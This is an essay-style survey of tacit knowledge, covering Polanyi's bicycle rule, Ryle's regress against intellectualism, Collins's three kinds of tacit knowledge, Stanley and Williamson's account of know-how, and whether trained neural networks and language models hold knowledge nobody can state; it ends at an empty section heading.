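# Tacit knowledge: does skilled behaviour require that anyone can say how it works?

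## What does it mean to know how to do something without being able to say how?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides what someone does even though they do not state it, and perhaps could not. The term and its usual example, riding a bicycle, come from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may have no idea how they keep their balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still go on cycling.

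The example raises the general question of whether doing something well requires that anyone, the rider or an observer, can say how it works. Philosophers have argued over versions of this question since the 1940s, and psychologists have tested what skilled people can report about themselves. The question has come up again with artificial neural networks, which do many things that neither they nor their makers can fully explain.

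### The cyclist's rule

A bicycle that leans to the right will fall to the right unless the rider does something. What riders do is steer a little to the right, which brings the wheels back underneath them; the University of Cambridge describes ordinary cycling as a constant run of such small corrections, made without thought. Polanyi worked out how sharp the curve has to be. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* the rule is that, for an angle of imbalance α and a speed v, the radius r of the curve should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the imbalance:

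r ∝ v² / α

The rule follows from two forces at the tyres. When a bicycle and rider of total mass m travel at speed v around a curve of radius r, the ground pushes up with a force mg, which supports their weight, and sideways with a force mv²/r, which bends their path. (Plus, a mathematics magazine, uses the same two forces to explain why velodrome tracks slope.) The lean angle α stays steady when the combined force points along the line of the bicycle, which happens when tan α = v²/(gr). At small angles tan α is almost equal to α, which gives Polanyi's proportion.

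At 5 metres per second (18 kilometres an hour), a rider leaning 5 degrees needs to follow a curve with a radius of about 29 metres to stop the lean from growing. Doubling the lean reduces that radius to about 14 metres, while doubling the speed at the original lean increases it to about 117 metres. In each case, the rider has to steer slightly tighter to come upright.

Hardly any cyclist knows this, and many are also wrong about simpler things. In *Tacit knowledge*, the management scholar Gourlay (2005) reports a 1988 study by Doyle in which most riders believed that they start a turn by pointing the handlebars where they want to go. The marks of wet tyres on dry ground showed that when a rider enters a turn quickly, the front wheel first swings briefly the other way. The University of Guelph's *Turning right to go left* (2023) explains that steering one way tips the bicycle the opposite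 way, and a rider needs that lean before they can follow the curve.

Gourlay's conclusion that Polanyi was "completely wrong" about how cyclists balance seems too strong, because the tyre marks concern the start of a deliberate turn, while Polanyi's rule concerns how to respond to an existing lean. The marks do show that people can ride well while sincerely misdescribing what their hands are doing.

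Learning the rule would not help much either. To ride by it, a cyclist would have to measure their lean and speed, do the division and set the handlebars to match, repeatedly and fast enough not to fall off. The sociologist Harry Collins, whom the philosopher Tim Thornton quotes in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, says that no human can do this but that a robot with much faster reactions might. In *Reduced Dynamics and Control for an Autonomous Bicycle*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2021) analysed something close to Collins's robot, a powered, riderless bicycle that steers by a written law. The law is simpler than Polanyi's and turns the front wheel in proportion to the lean. Their equations show that the wheel must turn towards the fall, as human riders would expect. Above a critical speed the bicycle then runs straight and stays up, and just below that speed it settles into a steady circle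 to one side or the other. Simulations and trials with the real machine agreed with the equations.

People can also know how to describe a skill without having it. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How* discusses Destin Sandlin, an expert cyclist whose friends built a bicycle with a gear that reverses the steering. One sentence fully describes the change, and Sandlin understood it, but he needed eight months of daily practice before he could ride the bicycle.

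Experts, for their part, were still arguing about bicycles long after everybody else had learned to ride them. When David Jones tried to build an unridable bicycle for a 1970 article in Physics Today, cancelling the gyroscopic effect of the front wheel left the machine quite easy to ride. In 2011 researchers in the United States and the Netherlands built a bicycle that cast doubt on the accepted account of why a riderless one stays up, as Dacey, in *Mystery of the riderless bike thickens*, reported. The French mathematician Emmanuel Carvallo had first analysed that effect in 1897. (This is a puzzle about the machine more than about the rider's skill, but the two work together on the road.)

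### Tacit, explicit, articulable, legible

Knowledge is explicit if its holder can state it, or if it is stored as a statement that the holder consults when using the knowledge. The second condition is meant to cover machines. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives the example of a question-answering program that stores the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". If the program looks up that sentence to answer a question, the sentence is part of the cause of the answer and helps to explain it.

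Tacit knowledge also helps to produce what the performer does, but the performer does not state it. It may still be articulable, meaning that someone could put it into words or symbols. Whether they can may depend on who they are, since Polanyi could write down the cyclist's rule and most cyclists could not. It may also depend on when they try. As Thornton points out, "cannot tell" might mean cannot at this moment or cannot ever. A knitter who cannot describe a stitch while making it may describe it well after watching a video of their own hands. In that case, their knowledge was tacit and articulable at the same time. Whether some knowledge is permanently tacit is a harder question, and Polanyi's own theory bears on it.

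"Legible" describes something that a given reader can read and follow, such as a page, a diagram, a program or a list of numbers. Whether a thing is legible therefore depends on who is reading it. An orchestral score is legible to a conductor but not to most of the audience. Linear B, the script of Mycenaean Greece, was legible to palace scribes in the thirteenth century BC, to nobody in 1940, and to specialists after Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952, though the marks on the clay had not changed. Legibility also depends on the reader's circumstances. A physicist can follow Polanyi's formula at a desk but get nothing from it on a wobbling bicycle.

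### Who needs the knowledge, and for what

Collins concludes that since a robot cyclist could ride by the formula, that part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". Thornton objects that this is a kind of action at a distance, because it implies that facts about a robot somewhere else alter what a human rider knows, or how they know it. Collins is considering what anyone at all could state about the task, whereas Thornton is considering how this particular rider grasps it.

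It helps to distinguish the performer, the person or machine that does the task, from the observer, anyone who watches, builds, studies or relies on the performer. A performer can also be their own observer, as when a tennis player studies film of their own serve, but studying a serve and hitting one are different activities.

Someone who says that explicit knowledge is necessary may also mean that it is necessary for having the competence in the first place, for deserving credit as someone who *knows*, for explaining the competence, or for relying on it. The table gives an everyday case for each of these four purposes and each party. Explicit knowledge is plainly needed in some of these cases but not in others.

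| Purpose | Explicit knowledge in the performer | Explicit knowledge in an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Having the competence | A visitor who has never seen the town reaches the station by following written directions. | A pocket calculator adds correctly because its designers could state a procedure for addition. |
| Being credited with knowledge | A pupil writes down the right answer without any working, and the examiner withholds marks. | A court accepts that a witness knows a face, though nobody in the room can say which features gave it away. |
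| Explaining the competence | A champion swimmer gives the coach a sincere but mistaken account of their own stroke. | A physicist who swims badly works out how the champion's stroke moves the water. |
| Relying on the competence | A pharmacist who knows a dose by heart still recites the rule behind it before trusting their memory. | A passenger boards a bus with no idea how the driver judges a gap, while an inspector keeps a bridge closed until the engineers show their calculations. |

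One of these purposes can be served without the others more often than one might expect. The swimmer in the table swims superbly but explains it badly. The bus passenger relies on the driver without any explanation, but has other reasons to trust him or her, such as the driver's licence and years of uneventful journeys.

Credit is the most contested of the four. In Thornton's example, a skilled typist who finds the keys without looking, a beginner who scans the keyboard for each letter, and an automatic machine all type the same page. On one possible analysis, the typist has tacit knowledge of where the keys are, the beginner has explicit knowledge, and the machine has no knowledge at all. Collins would also deny that the machine has tacit knowledge, because he holds that only something capable of explicit knowledge can have it. Others apply the term more freely. Calling the machine a "performer"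 leaves the question open, because the word implies only that the machine does the task.

Unlike the other three purposes, explanation requires somebody to hold explicit knowledge, because an explanation is itself a statement. Who has to hold that knowledge, and how much it has to contain, remain open questions. An explanation can also come later without affecting anything else. Polanyi allowed that studies of movement may reveal how cyclists balance, but answered that the cyclists knew how to ride before anyone had done the studies.

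### What a trained neural network is

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers. Its input is also numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture or a code for each piece of a word. These pass through many layers of simple units. In a typical design, each unit multiplies every number it receives by one of its own adjustable numbers, adds up the results, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it is not. If a unit receives 0.5 and 2, and its own numbers are 3 and −0.4, the total is 1.5 − 0.8, so it passes on 0.7. If its second number were −1 instead, the total would be −0.5 and the unit would pass on zero. The last layer's numbers are the network's answer, such as the label for a picture or a probability for each possible next word.

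The multipliers are the network's *weights*, and the numbers that the units pass on are its *activations*. The weights normally stay fixed after training and are the same for every input, but the network computes new activations each time.

The weights start out as random numbers and are then adjusted by a training program, not chosen by hand. The program runs the network on an example and compares the output with the correct answer. For every weight, it calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves the weight a small step in that direction. It repeats this with more examples an enormous number of times. For a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the first and longest stage of training consists mostly of predicting the next piece of a text.

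People design a neural network's layers, write its training program and select its examples, but none of that is a set of instructions for the task itself, in the way that a calculator's designers write instructions for addition. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* argues that a network lacks explicit knowledge of rules because it does not call up rules from a store of statements while it processes an input. Language models can be an exception, since they can follow written instructions in their input, or write out intermediate steps and then read them back. In those cases the model does use explicit statements, so the claim about missing rules applies only to what training leaves in the weights.

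### Seeing every number without being able to read them

Anyone who has the network's file can print every weight, record every activation while the network answers a question, change any number and run the question again. People who use a company's model over the internet usually cannot, because the company keeps the file. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a cyclist's brain.

Yet a person who has all these numbers may have no idea how the network does what it does, partly because there are so many of them. Reading through a network of seven billion weights at one per second, without sleep, would take about 220 years, and many networks are far larger.

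A single weight also means very little on its own, because its effect depends on what reaches it from earlier units and on what later units do with the result. Nobody could learn anything about French grammar or the edges of a cat's ear from the fact that a certain multiplier is −0.4. The weights are also unlabelled, and someone who searches them for the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" will not find it, even if the network gives the right answer every time.

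A patient person could also work through the network's whole calculation for one short question on paper. They would understand every multiplication and reach the network's answer, but they still might not be able to say why it was that answer, or what the network would do with a slightly different question. Someone reading a complete record of the tension in a cyclist's muscles, millisecond by millisecond, would be in much the same position. The record would not include Polanyi's short formula, so someone would still have to discover it.

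Ordinary software can be hard to read too. Computers run programs as bare machine instructions, which most programmers could not follow. But those instructions usually come from a version that a person wrote in a programming language, with named parts and perhaps some comments. A trained network has no such earlier version to recover, because training adjusted its numbers directly. Philosophers of science use the word *opacity* to mean that an observer cannot follow a system's steps even with full access to its parts. Like legibility, opacity depends on the observer, so the same file may be opaque to one reader and partly legible to another with better tools.

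## Can everything a skilled performer knows be put into words?

Polanyi thought that a skilled person always relies on something they cannot state, even when following written instructions. He developed this theory in two books, *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), and in papers from the same years. The theory starts from the psychology of perception, and cycling is just one of its examples.

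### From the clues to the whole

When people move a finger towards their face, it does not normally seem to grow, but it does if they watch it through a pinhole in a sheet of paper. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explains that the paper hides things at the edge of view, which helped to keep the finger's apparent size constant even though the person was not looking at them. Sensations from the eye muscles and the inner ear also help, and nobody can feel those directly.

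Polanyi concluded that people are aware of things in two ways. They have focal awareness of whatever they are attending to, and subsidiary awareness of the clues they rely on while attending to it. In a passage from *Personal Knowledge* quoted by Preston (2022), in *Gestalt Epistemology*, someone driving in a nail feels the hammer's head strike the nail, although only the handle touches their palm. They attend *from* the feelings in their hand *to* the nail. Polanyi called the combining of clues into a whole "integration", and the entire process "tacit knowing".

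Subsidiary awareness need not be unconscious. A skier on a steep slope is intensely aware of their body, as Polanyi points out, but cannot say by what principles they stay upright. Polanyi's explanation is that people can tell what they attend to, and that nobody can attend to a clue and rely on it at the same moment. (A pianist who starts watching their own fingers may have to stop playing.)

Faces were the example Polanyi used most. Almost any description of a friend also fits millions of strangers, yet we can pick out the friend at a glance. The British police had a kit called the Identikit, a file of slides showing 550 eyes, lips, chins and other features, from which a witness chose the closest matches to build a likeness. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) describe Polanyi's view of the kit in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, a guide to this literature that also promotes a computer memory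 they designed. For Polanyi, the kit communicates a face only because the witness can compare each chin with the face they remember, and they cannot say how they do that. Even a photograph may not be enough. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a suspected accomplice called Gold, and recognised him only in a film of him walking.

Even so, someone may be able to describe the clues. Preston observes that when Polanyi calls a clue "unspecifiable", he means that a particular person cannot specify it at a particular moment. A scientist might still specify it, or the same person might do so later. In one of Polanyi's favourite experiments, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed some of the syllables with an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shocks but could not correctly say which syllables preceded them. Polanyi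 adds that such clues were easy to observe once someone had identified them, and that some subjects in a related experiment avoided the shocks consciously.

Preston also objects that Polanyi extended "subsidiary awareness" to cover events in the nervous system that nobody can experience. Polanyi accepted this, replying that the term refers only to the part an event plays in producing what we perceive. But by that definition, almost any cause of a perception would count as something we are aware of. The theory is more convincing about hammers, because we can feel a hammer in the hand.

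### Does explicit knowledge rest on tacit knowledge?

Polanyi's boldest claim is that "all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge". His examples suggest an argument along these lines:

1. A statement can guide someone only if they know how to apply it.
2. A second statement might explain how to apply the first, but they would then have to know how to apply the second.
3. Nobody can get through an endless series of statements before acting.
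4. So everyone who uses a statement must, at some point, apply one without guidance from another.
5. The ability to do that is tacit knowledge.

Someone who has memorised a driving manual but never seen a car still has to find the parts it mentions and get the feel of them. A medical student who can recite the symptoms of a disease still has to learn to recognise them in a patient.

The first four steps seem right to me­thodical readers of very different schools, and a famous case of Ludwig Wittgenstein's supports them.

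A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. After 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008 and 1012, sincerely believing that this continues the series in the same way. The pupil could misread any further explanation too.

Step 5 is less secure. In an early book, Collins took the case to show that rules always leave something unsaid, and that tacit knowledge fills the gap. Thornton replies that Wittgenstein was rejecting that picture, and quotes him: "Every explanation which I can give myself I give to him too." The teacher has told the pupil the whole rule, "add two", but the pupil lacks the ability to follow it.

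The argument therefore shows that people must sometimes act without consulting a statement, but it does not show that what they know cannot be put into words. A pocket calculator also applies its rules without looking up further rules for applying them, yet its engineers can describe every circuit.

Polanyi also argued that to recognise a raincoat as mine, I must rely on features of it that I am not attending to and cannot specify. Thornton doubts both parts of this. Recognising a colour does not obviously depend on noticing something else first. And someone who lacks the vocabulary of tailoring may still be attending to the sleeve, and can point to it and say "because it looks like *this*".

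The same disagreement arises over surgeons, who know how the organs lie behind and around one another. Polanyi imagined a map of the body in a thousand thin slices. He granted that the map would fully determine where everything is, but denied that it would express what the surgeon knows. Thornton asks why it wouldn't, provided it also shows how the slices fit together.

Slices through the body provide a complete record of its anatomy, but a student has to practise to gain the surgeon's ability to picture what lies behind the liver.

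### Looking for what nobody has found

Polanyi also argued that discovery would be impossible if all knowledge were explicit. The argument comes from Plato's *Meno*, and the web page *more Meno* reproduces Polanyi's version from *The Tacit Dimension*. Someone who knows what they are looking for has no problem to solve, and someone who does not know cannot expect to find it. Polanyi's explanation is that people still solve problems because they have an "intimation" of the answer, a sense of some hidden coherence that they cannot yet state.

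In *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, Bradie (1974) replied that the paradox dissolves without any appeal to tacit knowing. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, agreed. In *Discussion*, Simon (1976) argued that the mistake is the premise that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem. As Chuma and colleagues summarise his reply, a problem is well posed once there is a test for solutions and a generator of candidates.

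Simon's example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone can look for an exception by taking the even numbers in order (the generator) and trying all the pairs of primes that might add up to each one (the test). For example, 28 is not an exception, because 5 + 23 = 28. This person can state exactly what they are looking for and how, without knowing whether an exception exists.

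I think this is enough to defeat the paradox, but searching with a generator and a test may take impossibly long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and hardly any of them are proofs. Simon therefore also argued that rules of thumb guide the search, and that people can in principle state them.

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A neural network proposes steps, Lean accepts or rejects the proof, and training adjusts the network based on the results. Chuma and colleagues report that it learned from some 80 million mathematical statements that software had translated into Lean. In a successor, AlphaProof Nexus, language models fill the gaps in unfinished proofs. Its most capable agent solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved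 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences.

Nobody had those proofs beforehand, but the test could be used to identify them once they were found. The first half of Simon's reply therefore holds up well wherever an exact test exists. The second half holds up less well. Part of the search follows procedures that people wrote, but how the network picks out promising steps is encoded in its weights, and nobody can state it as rules of thumb. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the test has moved the tacit part of discovery without removing it.

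Simon could answer that he said only "in principle", and no one has shown that the network's guidance can't be put into words. Still, the machines worked without anyone having done so. They also don't settle Polanyi's question of how a scientist sees that a problem is worth pursuing, because in the Erdős cases a person had already made that judgement.

### Collins's three kinds

Collins argues in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that the word "tacit" covers three different situations. *Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit only because of how people relate to one another. They may be keeping a secret, or may not realise that a newcomer needs to be told something. Any of this knowledge could be made explicit if someone made the effort.

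*Somatic* tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the human body and brain. Scientists can make it explicit in the sense of describing it well enough for a machine to reproduce it.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals pick it up by living in one. Collins's early example is telling whether someone who says "2, 4, 6, 8" is doing arithmetic, so that 10 comes next, or starting a chant that continues "who do we appreciate?" Greeting people also takes this kind of knowledge. A soldier can repeat the same salute all day, but someone who greets a colleague the same way every five minutes will seem to be joking or unwell. Collins does not expect anyone to make this kind of knowledge explicit in the foreseeable future. A handbook of greetings could list many cases, but its readers would still have to judge which case they were in, and the customs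 would keep changing.

Collins's best-known study concerns the first kind. In the early 1970s he followed scientists trying to build the TEA laser, a new gas laser powered by a sudden high-voltage discharge. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes what went wrong for many of them. The circuit diagrams showed a large capacitor, about the size of a car battery, connected to the laser's upper electrode. Because the capacitor was heavy, the natural place to put it was on the bench, but a laser built that way did not work. Scientists who had spent time with a successful group tended to copy that group's arrangement, with the capacitor hung upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, and their lasers might work.

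The difference was the length of the wire. A wire's inductance opposes changes in the current, and a longer wire has more inductance. For a voltage V and an inductance L, the current can rise no faster than V/L, so a long wire makes the discharge too slow. The scientists who copied the frame did not need to know this, although its inventor probably did. People in the field only later described the two arrangements in terms of inductance.

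Once they did, the instructions could include a line about short wires, so the laser is not evidence that some knowledge can never be stated. It shows that experts can leave out something essential without noticing, and would find out only when someone who had nothing but the instructions tried to follow them. Collins and Thorne add that an active science keeps producing new unwritten practices while it explains the old ones. Scientists might therefore eventually state each practice but never have stated all of them at any one time.

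### Can tacit knowledge be converted?

Some management scholars are more optimistic about putting tacit knowledge into words. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995), Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi treat tacit and explicit knowledge as two kinds of content, and hold that people can convert either into the other. In the step they call externalisation, people turn tacit knowledge into a metaphor, concept or model that others can use.

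Their best-known case is a bread machine. In 1985 engineers at Matsushita, now Panasonic, could not get a machine to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the team, became an apprentice to the head baker of a hotel in Osaka. She eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it, a movement she called a "twisting stretch". She and the engineers spent a year on trials, during which the engineers added ribs inside the dough case, before the machine could reproduce the movement.

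Haridimos Tsoukas objected in 2003 that this treats tacit knowledge as explicit knowledge that nobody has written down yet. On his view, people can display a skill and draw one another's attention to parts of it by talking, but they cannot convert it into statements. Nonaka and Georg von Krogh partly conceded the point in 2009, placing tacit and explicit knowledge on a continuum and accepting that nobody can represent the knowledge at its bodily end.

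The bread machine fits Tsoukas's view at least as well as Nonaka and Takeuchi's. No one could learn to knead from the phrase "twisting stretch", but it gave the engineers a goal, which they reached in their own way, using ribs instead of hands. The baker's knowledge stayed with him, and the company did not need a full statement of it to get good bread.

### Papers that physicists do not read

Collins and Thorne apply the idea of collective tacit knowledge to language models. They begin with a paper that Collins sent to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists, in which a physics professor argued that the usual detectors could not work. One recipient called the paper professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe science and decided not to pursue it.

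Their reasons included its style, an unfamiliar journal and author, and a suspicion that the journal's authors mostly cited one another. According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to other physicists in small, closed groups. Language models learn mainly from writing and do not take part in those conversations, so they lack this knowledge. Collins and Thorne argue that when the models seem to become cleverer, it is often because people have written down more of what they know.

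Collins and Thorne tested this in April 2025 with a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one holds a car and the others hold goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers a swap. Swapping doubles the chance of winning the car, from 1/3 to 2/3. In the new version, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 language models recommended swapping, while all ten people whose answers were counted wondered whether a survivor might prefer the goat.

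The contrast is striking, but Collins and Thorne excluded four of the 14 human answers they received, two of them for lacking an explanation. The models are also old now. The puzzle requires everyday good sense, whereas the original claim was about the judgement of specialists. Collins and Thorne predict that later models will pass once people have written about the puzzle, so a later success on it could not count against their view.

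New results in mathematics are harder for Collins and Thorne to accommodate. They write that language models fail on new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing. But Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026 mathematicians announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, that they had found with the AI model Fable. No human had written that answer down before. Collins and Thorne make an exception for fields where everyone agrees on the procedures, and mathematics may be one, but the exception would then cover a great deal of original work.

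This does not undermine Collins and Thorne's claim about physicists' judgement, since checking a counterexample does not involve deciding whose papers to take seriously. (*What Do Large Language Models Know?* defends tacit knowledge in language models, but in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which concerns the internal causes of an answer and not membership of a community.) The best reply starts from their own list of reasons, most of which the physicists were able to tell Collins. Several concern journals, authors and citations, which are well documented in print. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from written sources alone. If so, even if physicists acquire the judgement through conversation, there may be other ways to acquire it.

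Collins and Thorne answer that a model relying on statistics would dismiss everything new along with everything cranky. Physicists, by contrast, gave Joe Weber's claims about the sensitivity of his detectors a hearing because he had earned their respect. Researchers could test this by giving physicists and a language model the same unpublished manuscripts, some cranky and others merely strange. If the model rejected the strange manuscripts along with the cranky ones, Collins and Thorne would have good evidence for their view. If it sorted the manuscripts as the physicists did, it would have the competence without ever having taken part in their conversations.

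## Does acting skilfully require knowing facts about what one is doing?

Before Polanyi, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) had also argued that reliance on statements must end somewhere. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, he used a similar argument against what he called the "intellectualist legend", the theory that the intelligence of an action lies in the thinking that comes before it, and that the body only carries out the result. According to this theory, a chess player moves cleverly because they first consider some truth about chess, such as that rooks belong on open files, and then act on it.

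Ryle held that people can show intelligence directly in what they do. He thought that a clown who trips on purpose, at the right moment and without getting hurt, does not need a second, hidden performance in the head to make the trip skilful. Ryle called this *knowing how*, distinguished it from *knowing that* something is the case, and argued that nobody can define either in terms of the other.

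### The regress

The argument, which Ryle repeated in his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949), goes roughly like this:

1. To do anything intelligently, a person must first consider a proposition about how to do it, and must consider it intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that a person does.
3. So to consider the proposition intelligently, the person must first consider another one, about how to consider it.
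4. That one requires yet another, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can get through an endless series before acting, so nobody ever acts intelligently.

But people do act intelligently, so premise 1 must be false. Ryle compared the legend to an economy in which everybody hopes to borrow but no one can get a loan because no one has any money to lend.

Small (2017), in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, points out that Ryle had in mind both the moment when a person selects something they know and the moment when they carry it out. Ryle imagined a stupid chess player who memorises every maxim that a strong player can teach him. He may still fail to think of the right maxim when he needs it, fail to see that it applies, or apply it clumsily. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he could misapply that one too.

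The regress, like Polanyi's argument about statements, implies that people can use at least some skills without instructions, as Hertzberg (2023) concludes in *Acting automatically*.

### The Tortoise and the signpost

Ryle also borrowed a regress from a short dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. Achilles offers a Tortoise two premises, A and B, and a conclusion, Z, that plainly follows from them. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to accept C, that if A and B are true then Z is true. The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then adds D, that if A, B and C are true then Z is true, and the process can continue without end.

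In Ryle's version, the Tortoise is a dull pupil, and the teacher mistakenly keeps supplying truths when the pupil lacks the ability to infer Z from A and B. Logicians make the same distinction in their formal systems, which contain axioms (lines anyone may write down at the start) and rules of inference (permissions to write a new line given earlier ones). Without the rules, nobody could derive anything from the axioms.

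Jason Stanley, who has done most to revive the view that Ryle attacked, replies that a pupil who accepts "if A and B, then Z" but will not draw the conclusion has not understood the word "if". That may be right, but it relies on the disputed theory that understanding a word partly consists in being disposed to make certain inferences with it.

Besson, who is sympathetic to Ryle, raises a more troublesome criticism. In *Knowing how to reason logically*, she argues that treating logical competence as a disposition does little to avoid Carroll's regress and does not explain how ordinary people use what they know when they reason. Saying that the pupil lacks an ability locates the problem, but Ryle still has to explain what the ability is and how it produces this particular inference.

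Wittgenstein's pupil, who continued "add two" with 1004 and 1008, had the same trouble as Carroll's Tortoise, since any explanation was one more thing to interpret. Wittgenstein's answer was that interpreting has to stop in a practice. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (2026), quotes the remark that someone following a sign has learned through training to react to it in a particular way, and now does so. (Quine and Kripke raised a separate puzzle, about what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another.)

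### What the regress leaves standing

The argument refutes the claim that people must consult a fact before every intelligent action. It does not show that people act without knowing any facts, because they may be able to use a fact without consulting it first.

The philosopher Carl Ginet replied to Ryle's regress argument in 1975, in a passage that Small quotes. Someone leaving a room automatically turns the knob and pushes the door. They act on their knowledge that there is a door there and that turning the knob and pushing will open it, without saying either thing to themselves. If people can act on ordinary factual knowledge in this way, Ryle's regress gives no reason to think that know-how is anything other than factual knowledge.

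Some philosophers have tried to repair Ryle's regress argument by replacing "considering" a proposition with "employing" it. They suggest that employing knowledge also takes know-how, so the regress starts again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives two replies. Employing knowledge may be more like a reflex than an action, in which case it requires no know-how. And if employing knowledge-that always required a further skill, employing knowledge-how would seem to require one too, so Ryle would face the same regress.

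Ryle anticipated the reply that people know the relevant facts only "implicitly", and called it a shuffle. He objected that a fool might have all the same implicit knowledge and still perform like a fool. This is a good objection, but it no longer depends on the regress argument.

Ryle was also more optimistic than Polanyi about what an observer could state. He wrote that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. People made good arguments before Aristotle, and logicians later extracted the formulas those arguments followed. Ryle denied only that people had needed the formulas to make those arguments.

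### Knowing that this is a way to do it

In 2001 Stanley and Timothy Williamson developed the reply into a theory. If Hannah knows where the station is, she knows, of some place, that the station is there. If she knows who can play the piano, she knows, of some person, that they can play it. They thought "knows how" should work the same way. Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride a bicycle. She does not have to know every way, just as someone with one good recipe knows how to make pasta.

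Other languages complicate the argument. French speakers say *Marie sait nager*, "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian speakers can use two different verbs to say, without contradiction, that John knows how to play the piano and cannot play it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on knowledge-how replies that the Russian sentence may mean that John knows how *one* plays the piano but not how to play it himself. Tanney doubts that such phrases name two kinds of knowledge. Her puppy has learned to sit on command, and she could equally say that he knows how to sit when told or that he knows he should. Grammar seems unlikely to settle what a swimmer has that a non-swimmer lacks.

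Intellectualists have a better argument that does not depend on grammar and starts from a case of Katherine Hawley's. Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe does not mind the smoke, but he hates the way she taps the packet, which she does without noticing. Susie succeeds every time she tries, but she does not seem to know how to annoy him, because she lacks a true belief about the means. Knowledge of the means may matter too, and not just true belief, since someone who defuses a bomb by picking the correct wire by luck has not defused it intentionally.

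If knowing how to do something is what lets people do it intentionally, then knowing how seems to involve knowing that a particular method is a way to do it. Kieran Setiya objects that a person recovering from paralysis might clench their fist intentionally without believing that they can. Carlotta Pavese, a leading defender of intellectualism, replied in 2020 that this person may still have enough confidence, and that such confidence can amount to knowledge.

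Susie's case shows that reliable success is not enough for know-how. But she only needs to learn that tapping annoys Joe. The case gives no reason to think she must also know facts about how her fingers tap.

### The practical mode of presentation

The obvious objection is that someone can know the fact and still lack the skill. For example, a swimming instructor might point to a swimmer and tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The statement is true and the beginner believes it, but the beginner may still drown if thrown into the pool.

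Stanley later suggested that the beginner knows only how they could swim after training, but needs to know how they could swim in their present state. Glick raises difficulties for intellectualism on this point in *Practical modes of presentation* and elsewhere. In one of his cases, a skilled swimmer loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a film of herself swimming the day before and learns that *that* is how she can swim right now, but she would still drown.

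Stanley and Williamson themselves answered that the knower must think of the way of swimming under a "practical mode of presentation", where a mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Suppose John sees in a mirror a man whose trousers are on fire, and does not realise that he is looking at himself. He believes that *that man* is on fire, but not that *he himself* is, and only the second belief would make him run for water. Both beliefs are about the same fact. Similarly, Hannah might know of a way of cycling only as something she has watched, or in a practical way that goes with being able to ride.

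John Koethe objected that thinking of a way practically already presupposes know-how. Glick reconstructs the argument as follows. Stanley and Williamson seem to accept that if someone knows how to do a thing and nothing prevents them, they can do it. Suppose that Hannah thinks of a way of cycling practically but does not know how to carry it out. By their definition she would know how to ride, yet she might be unable to, even with nothing in her way. To rule this out, thinking of a way practically must include knowing how to carry it out, which makes the definition of know-how circular.

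Intellectualists could avoid the problem by allowing that people with know-how are sometimes, for no particular reason, unable to act. As Glick says, it would then be unclear what practical thinking contributes. He also finds the comparison with the mirror unconvincing. John would run for water if he thought of the burning man as himself, but nobody would say that Hannah could ride if she just thought about the instructor's cycling a little differently. If skilled people do have special thoughts about their movements, that may be because they already know how to make those movements.

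Pavese clarifies the idea of a practical representation by comparing it to a computer program. A program breaks a task down into operations that a particular system can already carry out. A machine that can add can multiply 6 by 4 by following the instruction "start at zero and add 6 four times", but a machine that cannot add would first need addition broken down into operations it can perform. On Pavese's account, a person represents a task practically when they represent it through instructions that break it down into operations they can already perform.

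The account now includes ability, which early intellectualists had tried to leave out. They said that a pianist who has lost her arms still knows how to play. Koethe's suspicion was therefore partly right, but the account is less circular than he feared, because the abilities Pavese takes for granted are much simpler than the skill they explain.

A program can also be a text, so the comparison does not imply that a skill contains something no one could ever state. An observer might write down all the instructions. But reading them would help only someone who could already perform the operations, and the performer might hold the instructions in a form they could not put into words. The practical mode therefore again allows for tacit knowledge, without implying that it is inexpressible.

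### Knowing a fact without being able to say it

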